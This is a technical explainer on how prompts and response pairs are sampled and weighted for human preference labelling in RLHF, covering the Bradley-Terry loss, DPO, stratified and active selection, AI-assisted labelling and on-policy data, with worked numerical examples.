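# Sampling and Weighting of Prompts and Outputs for Human Preference Labelling

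## How human comparisons become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any response, and the developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. It became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one of several training stages that now follow a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. Other stages include training the model on example responses and rewarding it for answers that a program can check.

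Raters are expensive, so they see only a small share of the prompts and responses that a developer could show them. Choosing that share is a familiar problem in statistics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), treats it as the design of an experiment in which every measurement costs money.

### One prompt from start to finish

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" The response from Google's Flan-T5-XXL is just "Jacob Zuma". The response from GPT-4 gives Cyril Ramaphosa's name and includes advice to check a recent source. The rater chose GPT-4's response.

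Some training typically comes before any such choice. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example responses that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. This produces a first policy, which is what researchers call a language model when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The developer then draws two or more responses to each new prompt from this policy, picks a pair, and shows it to a rater. The prompt and its pair of responses together are called a comparison.

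The rater's answer shows only which response they preferred, not whether either is good. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter on how developers collect comparisons, that the label can be useful even when both responses are wrong.

The developer then trains a reward model, which is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. This number is the model's score for a prompt and one response. Training raises the score of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. Developers commonly make only one pass through the comparisons because the model starts to memorise them after that.

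In the last step, the policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The developer also subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts in this step, none with human labels. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the policy can keep learning from material no rater has seen, which is a large part of the case for having a separate reward model.

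### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To turn choices into scores, the developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,a)$ for the score of response $a$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

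Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa response a score of 2 and the Zuma response a score of 1. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, so the model predicts that 73% of raters would choose the Ramaphosa response. The prediction is 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2, and 95% for a gap of 3.

The training loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

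$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected})\big).$$

The loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ if the rater picks Ramaphosa and $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$ if the rater picks Zuma. Each label also changes the gap in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the other outcome. A vote for Ramaphosa widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, and a vote for Zuma narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If 73 of every 100 raters vote for Ramaphosa, these changes cancel and the gap stays at 1. With enough labels on one pair, the fitted gap therefore settles at the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the first response over the second.

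The predicted preference between two responses to a prompt depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to that prompt changes none of the predictions, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. A response that scores 2 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another.

The assumption is quite strong. If $a$ scores 1 higher than $b$ and $b$ scores 1 higher than $c$, then $a$ must beat $c$ 88% of the time, whatever raters actually choose. It also uses one set of scores for all raters, although Liu and colleagues note that raters differ in expertise, attention and values.

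### Four decisions inside the loss

Over a whole dataset, the developer minimises the average of these losses. Papers often write it as an average "over $D$", the dataset, and leave it there. It is worth writing out where $D$ comes from:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(a,b) \sim q(\cdot \mid x)} \big[\, w(x,a,b)\; \ell_\theta(x,a,b) \,\big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the reward model's parameters, $p$ is the distribution of prompts, $q$ is the distribution of response pairs given the prompt, and $w$ is the weight of each comparison. Together $p$ and $q$ make up the sampling distribution. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the simplest version, in which both responses come from the fine-tuned policy and every weight is 1. Real projects depart from this version in many ways,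 and they can do so in four places.

Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from what customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface, removed near-duplicates, and allowed at most 200 prompts per user. Among the reward model's prompts, 45.6% asked for open-ended writing and 1.9% asked the model to extract information from a text, so open-ended writing had 24 times as much influence on the average as extraction. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe the training of Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where there is far too much traffic to label it all. They thinned out similar prompts, required at least 10% of the sample to be opening turns of a conversation, and let no single character supply more than 3%.

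Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used responses from the fine-tuned policy, and some used responses from later policies. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta drew the two responses to each prompt from two different models. For the chat characters, the developers sampled responses from a pool of policies and also had a model rewrite some responses following experts' instructions.

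Four responses to a prompt make six possible pairs, and nine make 36. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking covered every pair. A developer who pays for only one comparison per prompt has to choose a pair. Nie and colleagues filtered their pairs by limiting differences in features such as length and number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to score those features.

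The fourth decision is how much weight to give each pair. If every pair counts equally, a prompt with nine ranked responses (36 pairs) has six times the influence of a prompt with four (6 pairs). Ouyang and colleagues therefore divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs. Lambert gives another reason to handle a prompt's pairs together, which is that they are highly correlated, and a reward model overfits if they are scattered through the training data as though they were independent. Leaving all weights at 1 is also a decision, because it accepts whatever mixture the first three decisions produced.

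If labels were unlimited and the reward model were flexible enough to match every rater probability, the sampling distribution would not affect the fitted score gaps, provided it left no comparisons out. Actual reward models have limited labels and limited flexibility, so the scores they learn depend on what the developer sampled.

Many experiments on sampling use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the policy-training step above. For any given reward, the policy that best balances the score against the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting policy times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y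 \mid x)}$, where $\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting one, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. This term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, so the developer can put the log-ratio into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the score and train the policy directly on the comparisons. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 6 and lowered that of the rejected one by 4, the implied gap is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, which again corresponds to a 73% probability that the chosen response is preferred. Prompts, responses, pairs and weights enter this loss just as they enter the reward model's, so sampling results from one method are at least relevant to the other.

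### Two senses of reliable data

When people call preference data reliable, they may mean that a second rater would give the same labels, or that the dataset leads to the right reward model. These claims are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other.

In the South African president example, any second rater who knows the answer would also choose Ramaphosa, so the label is highly repeatable. But the chosen response is also much longer than the rejected one. If a dataset consisted of 1,000 comparisons like this, with the correct response always longer and the raters always in agreement, a reward model that scores correctness would fit the data perfectly, and so would one that scores length. The length model would then score a paragraph about President Zuma above the bare words "Cyril Ramaphosa". To prevent this, the dataset would need some pairs that set a short correct response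 against a long wrong one. More raters per pair would not help.

For the reverse case, suppose a pair has a true gap of 1. Two raters agree on it with probability $0.73^2 + 0.27^2$, or about 61%, which is not far above the 50% expected from coin flips. Yet 1,000 independent labels on that pair are enough to estimate the gap to within about 0.07 (one standard error). The disagreement helps because its frequency depends on the size of the gap. If raters always agreed, the loss would keep falling as the estimated gap grew, and the labels would put no upper limit on it.

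Measured agreement lies somewhat above 61%. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of the training data agreed 77.3% of the time. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people without AI tools relabelled a set of human-verified comparisons, and their labels matched the old ones 81% of the time by one measure and 76% by another. Such figures measure only how repeatable the labels are.

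Nie and colleagues had three raters label each pair in a sample from user traffic, then trained three reward models. The first used only the pairs where all three raters agreed, the second used every pair with one of its three labels picked at random, and the third used all the labels, including contradictory ones. On test pairs with unanimous labels, their accuracy was 70.9%, 71.0% and 70.6% respectively, against 66.8% for a baseline without this training, so discarding the disputed pairs did not improve accuracy. This does not mean a noisy label is worth as much as a clean one, since the unanimous training set was smaller. The raters were also judging how engaging a response was, which is a matter of taste, and the researchers warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

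Such filtering also exaggerates the gaps between responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, keeping only the pairs on which three raters agree cubes the odds of each choice, which triples every fitted difference in score. If raters split 73 to 27 on a pair, for example, the labels that remain after filtering split about 95 to 5. Accuracy would miss this change because it depends only on the order of the two responses, and filtering doesn't change the order.

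The noise mainly affected testing. On pairs with a single random label, the same three models scored between 58.9% and 60.2%, and the baseline scored 59.0%. A team with only that test set would have concluded that the training had almost no effect.

### Why the choice matters

The most obvious reason is cost. Lambert estimates that serious data collection costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and gives a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries spread over six weeks, as a smaller example. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, in 14 weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of near-ties rose sharply over the batches, because the improving policy tended to produce two good responses that raters struggled to choose between.

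The other reason is that labels become outdated as training changes the policy, which soon writes responses unlike the ones that raters saw. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy is partly meant to slow this down. Rafailov and colleagues explain that it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty can't prevent the drift entirely, because the policy has to change to improve.

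Nie and colleagues measured how their reward model aged. The model, from September 2024, predicted raters' choices with 72.5% accuracy on that month's batch of comparisons drawn from existing conversations, but with only 55.8% to 57.5% accuracy on the October, November and December batches. On comparisons that raters made while chatting live with the characters, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to between 50.0% and 51.3%, which is close to chance. Changes in the policy may not explain the whole drop, because the product and its users' prompts were also changing in those months.

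On the December batch of existing conversations, the November reward model scored 61.9%. Adding December's labels to the training data raised the score to 74.2%. Ackermann and colleagues call new human labels costly and time-consuming, so they try to reuse the old comparisons instead, giving more weight to responses the current policy is likely to generate.

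## Choosing which prompts to label

Before choosing prompts, a developer has to choose a target distribution over prompts, which describes where the reward model needs to be accurate. The obvious choice is to match user traffic, so that if 2% of requests are medical, medical prompts get 2% of the weight. This minimises the average error per request, but the most common requests dominate that average.

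A developer could also give every topic equal weight. Ouyang and colleagues sorted their prompts into ten categories, so under this rule extraction would rise from 1.9% to 10% and open-ended writing would fall from 45.6% to 10%. But the result depends on how the developer draws the categories, since splitting extraction into two would nearly double its share.

A developer can also multiply each topic's frequency by an estimate of how much harm a bad answer on that topic would do. If a bad medical answer is estimated to do ten times as much harm as a bad answer elsewhere, the medical share of the target rises from 2% to about 17%.

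What people ask depends on what the model can already do, so traffic isn't a neutral default either. Customers rarely sent instructions to plain GPT-3, so OpenAI's contractors had to write the prompts for the first InstructGPT models. Choosing the wrong target can also make a model's outputs less useful to its users. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks, and compared the results with their own fine-tuned model on customers' prompts. Raters preferred the FLAN version only 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8%. The researchers attributed this partly to the mix of tasks. Classification and question answering are common in public datasets because they are easy to score automatically, but they made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

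Developers publish little about how they choose prompts to label. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what they disclose, Meta had raters write the prompts for Llama 2, and in its documentation for Llama 4 it mentions only classifiers that select "high-quality" prompts and responses. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released both its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

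### Oversampling a rare topic

Suppose a developer has a budget of 1,000 labels and 2% of traffic is medical. Drawing prompts at random would put about 20 of those labels on medical prompts. In stratified sampling, the developer sorts the prompts into groups and decides how many to draw at random from each, for example 300 medical prompts and 700 others.

If the target is still user traffic, medical prompts now have 15 times too much influence on the loss. The developer corrects this with importance weights, which are each group's share of the target divided by its share of the sample. The weight is 0.02/0.30 = 1/15 for a medical label and 0.98/0.70 = 1.4 for any other. The weighted counts are 300/15 = 20 and 700 × 1.4 = 980, the same as in the proportional sample.

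The extra 280 medical labels make estimates for medical prompts more precise. Suppose the developer wants to know how often the reward model agrees with raters on those prompts, and the true figure is 70%. With 20 labels, the standard error is 10 percentage points, so the developer could barely distinguish the model's agreement rate from the 50% expected by chance. Using 300 labels reduces the standard error to 2.6 points.

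The price is precision on traffic as a whole. If agreement is 70% everywhere, the standard error of the overall figure rises from 1.45 to 1.70 points, which is what 728 equally weighted labels would give. This number is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\frac{1000^2}{300 \times (1/15)^2 + 700 \times 1.4^2} \approx 728.$$

The developer gives up the equivalent of 272 labels on the traffic average to make the medical estimate almost four times as precise. Whether this is a good trade depends on the target. The table gives the effective sample size of both samples under three possible targets.

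| Target | Medical share of target | 20 medical, 980 other | 300 medical, 700 other |
|---|---|---|---|
| User traffic | 2% | 1,000 | 728 |
| Medical mistakes cost ten times as much | 17% | 467 | 925 |
| Medical and other prompts count equally | 50% | 78 | 840 |

The proportional sample is ideal for the first target but nearly useless for the last, while the oversampled one is decent for all three. A developer who is unsure of the target, or expects it to change, has a good reason to oversample. They can recompute the weights for a new target without buying more labels, if they recorded the sampling rates.

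### Weights hidden in rankings

It is easy to change the weights of prompts by accident. Ranking $K$ responses to a prompt yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, which grows roughly with the square of $K$. Suppose raters rank nine responses to each medical prompt, because the developer wants extra care there, and four to every other prompt. If every comparison counts equally, medical prompts are 2% of the prompts but make up

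$$\frac{0.02 \times 36}{0.02 \times 36 + 0.98 \times 6} \approx 11\%$$

of the loss. Averaging the loss within each prompt, as Ouyang and colleagues did, brings this back to 2%. Handling a prompt's comparisons together also saves computation, because the reward model can score each of nine responses once instead of eight times.

Averaging gives a ranking of nine responses the same weight as a ranking of four, although the longer ranking took more work and contains more information. It has six times as many pairs but less than six times the information, because the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. A developer who wants longer rankings to count for more can choose their weight deliberately.

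### Picking prompts by uncertainty

Stratified sampling only helps with groups that the developer thought of in advance. The alternative is active selection, in which the developer scores the candidates by how useful their labels are likely to be and labels those that score highest. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure of the reward model's uncertainty as the score.

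They assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of known features, $r(x,a) = \phi(x,a)^\top\theta$. The features $\phi$ could come from a language model with its last layer removed. A comparison between $a$ and $b$ then gives information about $\theta$ only in the direction $z = \phi(x,a) - \phi(x,b)$. The algorithm keeps track of the directions already labelled in a matrix $H$, and computes the uncertainty of a new comparison from it:

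$$H = \lambda I + \sum_s \sigma'(z_s^\top\hat\theta)\, z_s z_s^\top, \qquad u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the current estimate, $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $H$ invertible. The uncertainty is high if few earlier labels lie in the direction of $z$. At each step, the algorithm finds the most uncertain pair of responses for each prompt, sends the prompt with the highest uncertainty to a rater, and refits the reward model.

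Das and colleagues argue for this with a construction in which random sampling fails. There are $N$ prompts with two responses each. All the prompts have $z = (1, 0)$ except one, which has $z = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true parameters are $\theta = \alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the first response is better by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

With far fewer labels than prompts, random sampling will probably miss the exception. The reward model then learns only that the first feature is good. If every label favours the better response, the best fit within the allowed size of $\theta$ is $\hat\theta = (\alpha, 0)$, which gives the exception a gap of $-\alpha/2$. The model therefore prefers the worse response there, and more labels on the ordinary prompts won't correct this. With $N$ = 10,000 prompts, 100 labels and $\alpha = 2\log(N-1) \approx 18.4$ as in the proof, the probability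 of this failure is at least 98%, and the loss on the exception is 9.2 units of reward.

Active selection chooses the exception almost immediately. In their experiments, Das and colleagues use a simpler matrix that omits the slope factor. With that matrix and $\lambda = 1$, every prompt starts with an uncertainty of 1. One label on an ordinary prompt lowers this to 0.71 for all the ordinary prompts but only to 0.94 for the exception, so active selection chooses the exception next.

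Again, how much this should worry a developer who samples at random depends on the target. Das and colleagues define error as the loss on the worst prompt. If the loss is instead averaged over 10,000 equally common prompts, the same mistake adds about 0.001 per prompt. A developer who cares about overall traffic would hardly notice that, but the mistake might matter a great deal to one who cares about rare, dangerous requests.

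They prove that the worst-prompt error of their own method shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ labels (ignoring logarithmic factors), so halving the bound takes about four times as many labels. The proof requires fixed features and a score that is linear in them. In a neural reward model the features usually change during training, and Liu and colleagues caution that designs of this type often rely on local approximations to the reward model.

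The experiments are encouraging but fairly artificial. In one, GPT-2 had to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the simulated rater. From a pool of 5,000 comparisons, a reward model trained on an actively chosen 5% was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. In another, on dialogue data from Anthropic, the policy trained with active selection won 60% of the time against the one trained with random selection. For the second experiment, the researchers built the training pool so that more than half of its pairs had close scores, and they say random sampling is more likely to do badly in such a setting. The reward model that judged the winners also supplied the true scores.

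### Why uncertainty picks near-duplicates

Real projects send prompts to raters in batches, which creates a problem for any rule based on uncertainty alone. A prompt might be in the pool ten times, each time with a different pair of responses. If the reward model's uncertainty is high for one of these pairs, it is probably high for the rest. One label might remove most of that uncertainty, but the uncertainty scores don't change until the batch comes back, so all ten pairs go to the raters.

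Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. Their pool had about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, but only about 14,000 distinct posts. They measured uncertainty by the disagreement among several small models trained on the same labels, and selected comparisons in batches of 320. When they selected by disagreement alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct, and some appeared more than ten times. This method did no better than random sampling on Reddit posts.

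Their method, BAL-PM, adds a second term to the score, which rewards variety among the chosen prompts. It represents each prompt by a vector from the language model's last layer and estimates the entropy of the chosen prompts, a measure of how widely they are spread. For a candidate $x$, the combined score is

$$U + \beta\Big(\log D(x) - \tfrac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big).$$

$U$ is the disagreement among the small models. $D(x)$ is twice the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, so it is large for unusual prompts. $n(x)$ is the number of prompts already chosen within that neighbourhood. $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm, and $d$ and $\beta$ are constants the researchers tuned. With $d = 1$, the first chosen neighbour lowers the bracket by 1, the second by a further 1/2 and the third by a further 1/3.

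Updating $n(x)$ takes little compute, so it can be done after every pick, even in the middle of a batch. Choosing a prompt then immediately makes its near-copies less likely to be chosen, before the prompt is labelled. Almost all of BAL-PM's batches contained only distinct prompts.

BAL-PM matched random sampling with about 33% fewer labels on Reddit posts and about 68% fewer on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which were absent from the training pool. The labels came from real people, and the reduction on Reddit stayed at 31% to 33% with much larger language models. Removing either term made the results worse, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. However, random sampling also repeated prompts in this pool, and a fairer baseline would have randomly sampled one pair per prompt until the prompts ran out. Melo and colleagues measured only how well the reward models predicted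 labels and did not train policies with them.

The entropy term targets even coverage of the feature space, regardless of what users actually ask. This didn't hurt accuracy on ordinary Reddit posts, but it could waste labels elsewhere. The researchers warn that nonsensical prompts may score highly if they lie far from all the others.

### Scoring prompts before anyone labels them

An existing reward model can also help to rule out prompts that would add little to training. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws several responses to each prompt from the policy, uses a reward model to predict the preference between each pair, and scores the prompt by the variance of these predictions. "Are you an AI assistant?" scores close to zero because the responses are nearly the same. "How to hack a computer?" might produce some responses that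 comply and others that refuse. If half the responses have a reward of 2 and the other half have a reward of -2, the variance is about 0.12.

They prove that, in DPO, the size of a prompt's gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. Low-variance prompts therefore can't change the policy much, although high variance doesn't guarantee a useful change. In one experiment, they trained on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using its original labels. The resulting policy did better than one trained on the whole dataset.

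The method's weakness is that it needs the existing reward model to be roughly right. If the model wrongly gives a harmful and a harmless response the same score, the prompt seems not worth labelling, even though it is one of the most valuable in the pool. The bound for the practical version of the method includes an extra term for such errors.

### Human or AI labels

A developer can also label many more prompts by giving some of them to a simulated rater, which is far cheaper than a person. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method from the Allen Institute for AI that learns from data which prompts still need human labels. The researchers first collected MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 comparisons that both people and GPT-4 had labelled. They could then build many versions of it, each with a different subset of human labels, and train a reward model on each.

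The researchers described each mixture by counting the human-labelled comparisons that had certain features, such as a given prompt length or degree of similarity between the two responses. They then fitted a quadratic regression to predict the reward model's score on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, from these counts. The regression can estimate a new mixture's score without training another reward model, so they simulated many mixtures and kept the one with the highest estimate.

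The best mixture for MultiPref used about 37% human labels and outscored the fully human version, and similar patterns appeared on other datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex. This may be because GPT-4 labels simple prompts well enough, while people also struggle with the hardest ones. The method optimizes for RewardBench performance, so the mixture it picks may be wrong for a product whose users ask about other things. It also needs a starting dataset with both human and AI labels.

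The simulated rater can also use human labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the labelling models received nearly the same guidelines as the human raters, along with up to eight already labelled comparisons as examples.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, let the simulated rater label everything, then look for its mistakes. They train a reward model on the AI labels and use it to score both responses in every comparison. They then subtract the score of the response the AI rejected from the score of the one it chose. A large positive gap means the label fits the general pattern. A strongly negative gap suggests a mistake, so the method reverses the label. People label comparisons from the uncertain region just above the strongly negative gaps, and the process repeats with a new reward model. On two datasets, *RLTHF* matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the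 human work.

This approach can catch occasional mistakes but is weak against consistent ones. If the simulated rater always prefers the longer response, the reward model will learn to give longer responses higher scores, and the wrong labels will have large positive gaps. Xu and colleagues had people check a sample of the comparisons with large positive gaps and found no serious disagreement in their experiments. But the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 comparisons in a pool of 100,000, so it could easily miss a bias confined to a rare topic such as medicine.

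## Generating the responses that raters compare

If raters never see an excellent response, their labels contain no direct evidence about how to score one. Whether they see one depends on coverage, the degree to which the sampling distribution gives probability to everything that matters under the target distribution.

### Measuring coverage

Suppose every response to a prompt is poor, fair, good or excellent. The table gives the probability of each grade under the policy the developer started with, the current policy, and the policy that training will eventually produce. The last of these is the target, because the reward model will have to score its responses.

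| Policy | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 50% | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| Current | 20% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Later (target) | 5% | 25% | 40% | 30% |

A simple measure of coverage is the largest ratio of target probability to sampling probability, which is also the largest importance weight. A lower value means better coverage. The value is 1 if the two distributions are identical and infinite if the sampling distribution gives zero probability to a response that the target includes. In this example, the excellent responses have the largest ratio, which is 0.30/0.01 = 30 for the starting policy and 0.30/0.05 = 6 for the current one.

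*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that needs no target policy. It is the average number of responses a policy has to generate to get an optimal one. If only excellent responses count as optimal, this average is 100 for the starting policy and 20 for the current one. The chance that $N$ draws include no optimal response is at most this average divided by $N$.

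Neither measure accounts for a reward model's ability to generalise from one response to another. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures coverage by the features of the responses. Its coverage number is the smallest $C$ for which the target's variance, in every direction of feature space, is at most $C$ times the sampling distribution's. It is never larger than the probability ratio and can be much smaller. But if length is a feature and all the sampled responses are equally long, $C$ is infinite for any target in which lengths vary.

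### Where the two responses come from

The next table shows which pairs raters would see under the main ways of drawing them. It assumes that a pool of different models produces responses of each grade a quarter of the time, and that the method for picking the best and worst of eight responses ranks the grades correctly.

| Source of the pair | At least one excellent | Excellent against good | Excellent against poor |
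|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the later policy (target) | 51% | 24% | 3% |
| Two from the current policy | 10% | 2.5% | 2% |
| One current, one starting | 6% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Two from a pool of models | 44% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Best and worst of eight from the current policy | 34% | 0.005% | 27% |

When both responses are sampled from the current policy, 70% of the pairs compare a fair response with a poor, fair or good one. These comparisons are useful for making the next small improvement, but very few pairs include an excellent response.

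Replacing one of the two samples with a response from the starting policy makes that region even emptier, and 60% of the pairs now contain a poor response. But it also lets raters keep seeing the kinds of response that the current policy has almost stopped generating.

A pool of models produces a wider range of responses than a single model. *TaP* (2025) describes an extreme case with 65 models, whose responses to a single prompt make 2,080 possible pairs. To reduce the number of labels needed, the method sorts the 65 responses into five clusters and keeps one from each, which leaves ten pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also generates its candidates with a pool of models.

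A pool may be worse than the grades in the table suggest. Another model's excellent responses can differ from the policy's own in wording, layout and length, so the labels may cover responses that the policy would never produce. Lambert gives this as a reason to prefer responses from closely related models. The paired models for Llama 3 were a compromise, since both were Meta's own but could differ in training data and methods. Raters could also edit the response they had chosen, which added some responses better than any the models had produced.

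Taking the best and worst of $N$ samples produces pairs made up mostly of very good and very bad responses, with few in between. In the example, an excellent response is paired with a good one in only 1 of 20,000 pairs, although that distinction will matter most for the later policy. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee and Balcan, 2026) describes this as a tradeoff. A larger $N$ widens the gap between the two responses, which makes learning easier, but reduces connectivity, the extent to which the comparisons link all the responses to one another.

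*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that DPO worked best when the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the mean reward, rather than when it was the worst response available. The paper proposes choosing the highest-scoring of all $N$ samples and rejecting the lowest-scoring of just five. The rejected response then only roughly matches the two-standard-deviation target, since the lowest of five normally distributed rewards averages 1.2 standard deviations below the mean.

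Developers can also discard pairs without a strong preference after rating. The *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* (2025) describes a speech-editing model for which people rated 20 responses per prompt on a five-point scale. The developers kept only pairs whose ratings differed by more than 3, so if the ratings were whole numbers, every remaining pair would consist of a 5 and a 1. Meta's raters recorded on a four-level scale how strongly they preferred a response, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that training used only pairs from the two strongest levels.

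### The case for on-policy responses

The main argument for sampling from the current policy is that coverage can improve during training, whereas a fixed dataset sampled from the starting policy keeps the same coverage. Training on the first batch of labels moves the policy towards the target, so the next batch contains more of the responses that matter, and training on that batch moves the policy closer still.

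Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for DPO. Let $C$ be the worst coverage number among policies up to a distance $R$ from the target, where $R$ also limits the size of the policy's parameters. To reduce the error in those parameters to $\varepsilon$, a learner with only the starting policy's responses needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C \log(R/\varepsilon)$. With $C$ = 1,000, $R$ = 7 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the first learner needs 100,000 labels and on-policy DPO needs about 5,000. Both need around $C$ labels before they learn much. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that the policy is a simple function of fixed features.

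In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned from a simulated rater, and a GPT-4 judge compared its responses with a reference model's. Its win rate, corrected for length, rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds of on-policy DPO. Three passes over a fixed set of pairs gave 41.3%. The on-policy run had new labels in every round, so some of its advantage may come from having more labels rather than from labelling the current model's own responses.

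Meta's chat characters provide some evidence from real users, though it concerns prompts rather than responses. Nie and colleagues trained one copy of a policy on prompts from conversations with the latest model and another on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts scored 10.6% higher on their measure of how deeply users engaged.

*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy data helps mostly on tasks with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, and makes little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. It recommends mixing on-policy and off-policy data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) finds that whether on-policy or off-policy data works better varies between models, and attributes this to how far each model's preference training has progressed.

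### Repeated rounds in practice

A strictly on-policy method would need new labels after every update, which is impractical with human raters. Lambert notes that developers use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. They collect a batch, train on it, and sample the next batch from the updated model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a cheaper option, generating one on-policy batch before training starts and mixing it with existing data.

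Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds and gave raters more complex prompts as the models improved. It trained each reward model on the labels from every round so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. For its chat characters, Meta trained 15 successive versions of the policy.

Nie and colleagues' results support keeping the old labels for the reward model. Their December 2024 model, trained on all the batches up to then, scored 74.2% on September's comparisons from existing conversations, compared with 72.5% for the September model. The later labels therefore did not reduce the reward model's accuracy on older responses, though they did not improve it much.

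Human labelling makes rounds hard to schedule. Lambert explains that suppliers plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a developer can't simply postpone a batch if the policy isn't ready. Raters may then spend the last weeks of a contract comparing responses from a model the developer has little confidence in. Lambert adds that the need for on-policy data is poorly documented, and developers have published few controlled comparisons of how they generate responses.

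### How repeated rounds can narrow the policy

Sampling from the current policy can also make the policy's responses less varied. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. IPO maximises the chance that the policy's response beats one from the sampling distribution, minus the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

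Suppose three responses have true scores of 2, 1 and −3, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and the penalty strength is 0.1. If the sampling distribution is also uniform, the trained policy makes the best response 4.8 times as likely as the second best. If the top two responses instead make up 90% of the samples, split equally, the best becomes 8.1 times as likely, even though the raters' preferences are the same. The top two both beat the worst response almost every time, so comparisons with it do little to separate them. A better policy samples the worst response less often, so the next round separates the top two more sharply.

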